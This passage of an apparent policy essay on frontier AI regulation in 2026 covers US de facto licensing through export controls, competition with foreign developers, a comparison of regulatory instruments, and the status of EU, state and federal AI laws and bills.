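In June 2026 the US government exercised much of the power that critics of licensing fear, without a new law from Congress. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a chronology, though its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a left-leaning think tank and not a neutral source on this administration. On June 2 the president signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce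 Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

The administration finished its review framework in August but didn't publish it. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office, senators asked which legal powers the administration intended to use and which officials made the decisions. Sen. Mark Warner, one of the five Democrats who signed, called the oversight unpredictable and the standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

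Such power invites abuse. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court when the export controls came. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party's campaign early access to a new model and denies it to the other party, or that approves a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

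This is the most serious objection to licensing, but it isn't a reason to leave the law as it is. In 2026, a president could restrict models without a published standard or a clear route of appeal. A statute could require a published standard, a clear route of appeal, written reasons and a time limit, and the think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary power on roughly those terms. Legal limits work only if courts enforce them and officials obey, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could still use a licensing office to do it.

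### Foreign rivals

A national rule doesn't bind developers abroad, but how much this matters depends on the rule. If testing delayed every American release by one month, the lead of publicly released American models over the best Chinese open-weight model would shrink from about three months to two and stay there, because American developers would keep training in the meantime. If a rule halved the speed at which American developers improve their models, the lead would soon disappear. Foreign competition is therefore a strong argument against a unilateral speed limit but a weak one against testing.

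Governments have some influence over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, but the EU can't control what the company does at home. The United States can restrict sales of advanced chips, though smuggling weakens these restrictions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China.

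Slowing down could still be worthwhile if the danger is great enough, since a catastrophe caused by an American developer would do the same damage regardless of who was in second place. But the benefit shrinks if a foreign developer takes the same risk a few months later.

### Matching the instrument to the failure

The safety test from the earlier example illustrates what each instrument can do. The test costs 10 and saves buyers 6 and outsiders 30. We assume that lost sales make up 7 of the 10 when a close rival is ready to release first.

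| Instrument | Failure it addresses | Effect on the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Buyers can't judge safety | Buyers pay up to 6, still less than 10 | Protects outsiders only if buyers care about them |
| Liability | Firms don't pay for harm to others | The firm tests once it bears about 13% of outsiders' harm | Harm is hard to trace, and no firm can pay for a catastrophe |
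| Licensing | Firms release products that are unsafe for outsiders | The firm has to test | Wrong tests, capture and political abuse |
| Common rule on speed | Firms race | The cost falls from 10 to 3, so buyers' 6 covers it | Foreign rivals and secret work |
| Antitrust action | Firms overcharge or block rivals | None directly, and a new rival may add to lost sales | Ignores harm to outsiders |
| Public developer | No firm will pay for useful work | The public developer tests, but others may not | Could become one more racer |

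The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when firms understand their risks better than regulators do and can pay for the harm they cause. Regulation, he argued, works better when firms could not pay or when victims would never identify who harmed them. For AI, this suggests relying on liability when an agent deletes a stranger's files, and requiring a check before release for a model that could help cause an epidemic.

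A public developer makes the most sense for work that customers won't pay for. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that a government chatbot would add little to a crowded market, but the heavy private investment they describe goes to products that sell. Public computing power for independent safety research would support work that mostly benefits people who don't buy those products.

### More competitors or a slower race

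Antitrust policy is meant to strengthen competition, whereas a rule limiting developers' speed would restrict one form of it. Goldstein and Salib note a related conflict within the antimonopoly program, because some of its tools manage a monopoly while others create competitors to it.

The conflict is sharpest for a breakup that turns one frontier developer into two. In Gan's main scenario, each added developer makes a catastrophe more likely. Polborn's model has the opposite result, so the question remains open, but Gan's result is a reason not to assume that a breakup is harmless. Separating layers of the industry is less risky. If Google had to sell either its cloud business or its model business, the number of frontier developers would stay the same. Requiring equal access to chips and data centers carries an intermediate risk, because it protects existing customers but also makes it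 easier for another company to become a frontier developer.

Reducing the number of developers also carries a danger, because a merger, a broad antitrust exemption or a licensing test that only incumbents can pass could each create a protected monopoly that nobody supervises. Such a firm would have no rival to race, but it would still ignore harm to outsiders. Chile's inspection monopolies stayed honest under a kind of close supervision that no frontier developer faces.

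Korinek and Vipra's combination of opening the market and setting standards avoids both dangers if the standards come first. Once a common rule limits the speed of development and requires testing, a new competitor can lower prices without pulling the others into a faster race. If a government opens the market first and promises standards later, new competitors join the race before any rule limits it.

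### The law in December 2026

Existing laws rely mostly on disclosure, but the newest American proposals go much further. Hashim and colleagues describe the three main bills in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Law or bill | Status on December 5, 2026 | Main duty of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
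| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Undergo independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
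| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators |

The EU's law is the strongest now in force. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which makes its developer subject to the duties in the table. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It also directly addressed a harm to third parties by banning apps that make fake nude images of people, effective December 2, 2026.

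California's law requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, and it protects employees who report dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. New York's law is similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring published safety frameworks. Neither state can block a release under these laws, so the laws help mainly where customers, staff or investors react to what they read.

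For a year the federal government tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because of this clause. The July FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while its federal audit system would take years to build. In September the group and its allies asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states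 to go further. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the failures in this debate. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would make them pay for part of the external cost. It would also let the regulator require common limits on how fast capabilities grow. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to apply, which is as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's main scenario.

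The act has one Republican sponsor, and the FRONTIER Act lost its Republican co-author when Trahan revised it. Any bill Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, a step toward the audits in its voluntary accord.

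These American measures mostly concern catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That would not cover software that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants, or a chatbot that gives 10,000 people the wrong election date. The EU's act does cover such harms. It bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it treats hiring software and systems meant to influence votes as high-risk. But the EU has postponed the duties for those two uses until December 2027. An American job applicant has to rely on older discrimination law, as Derek Mobley is doing in his suit against Workday.
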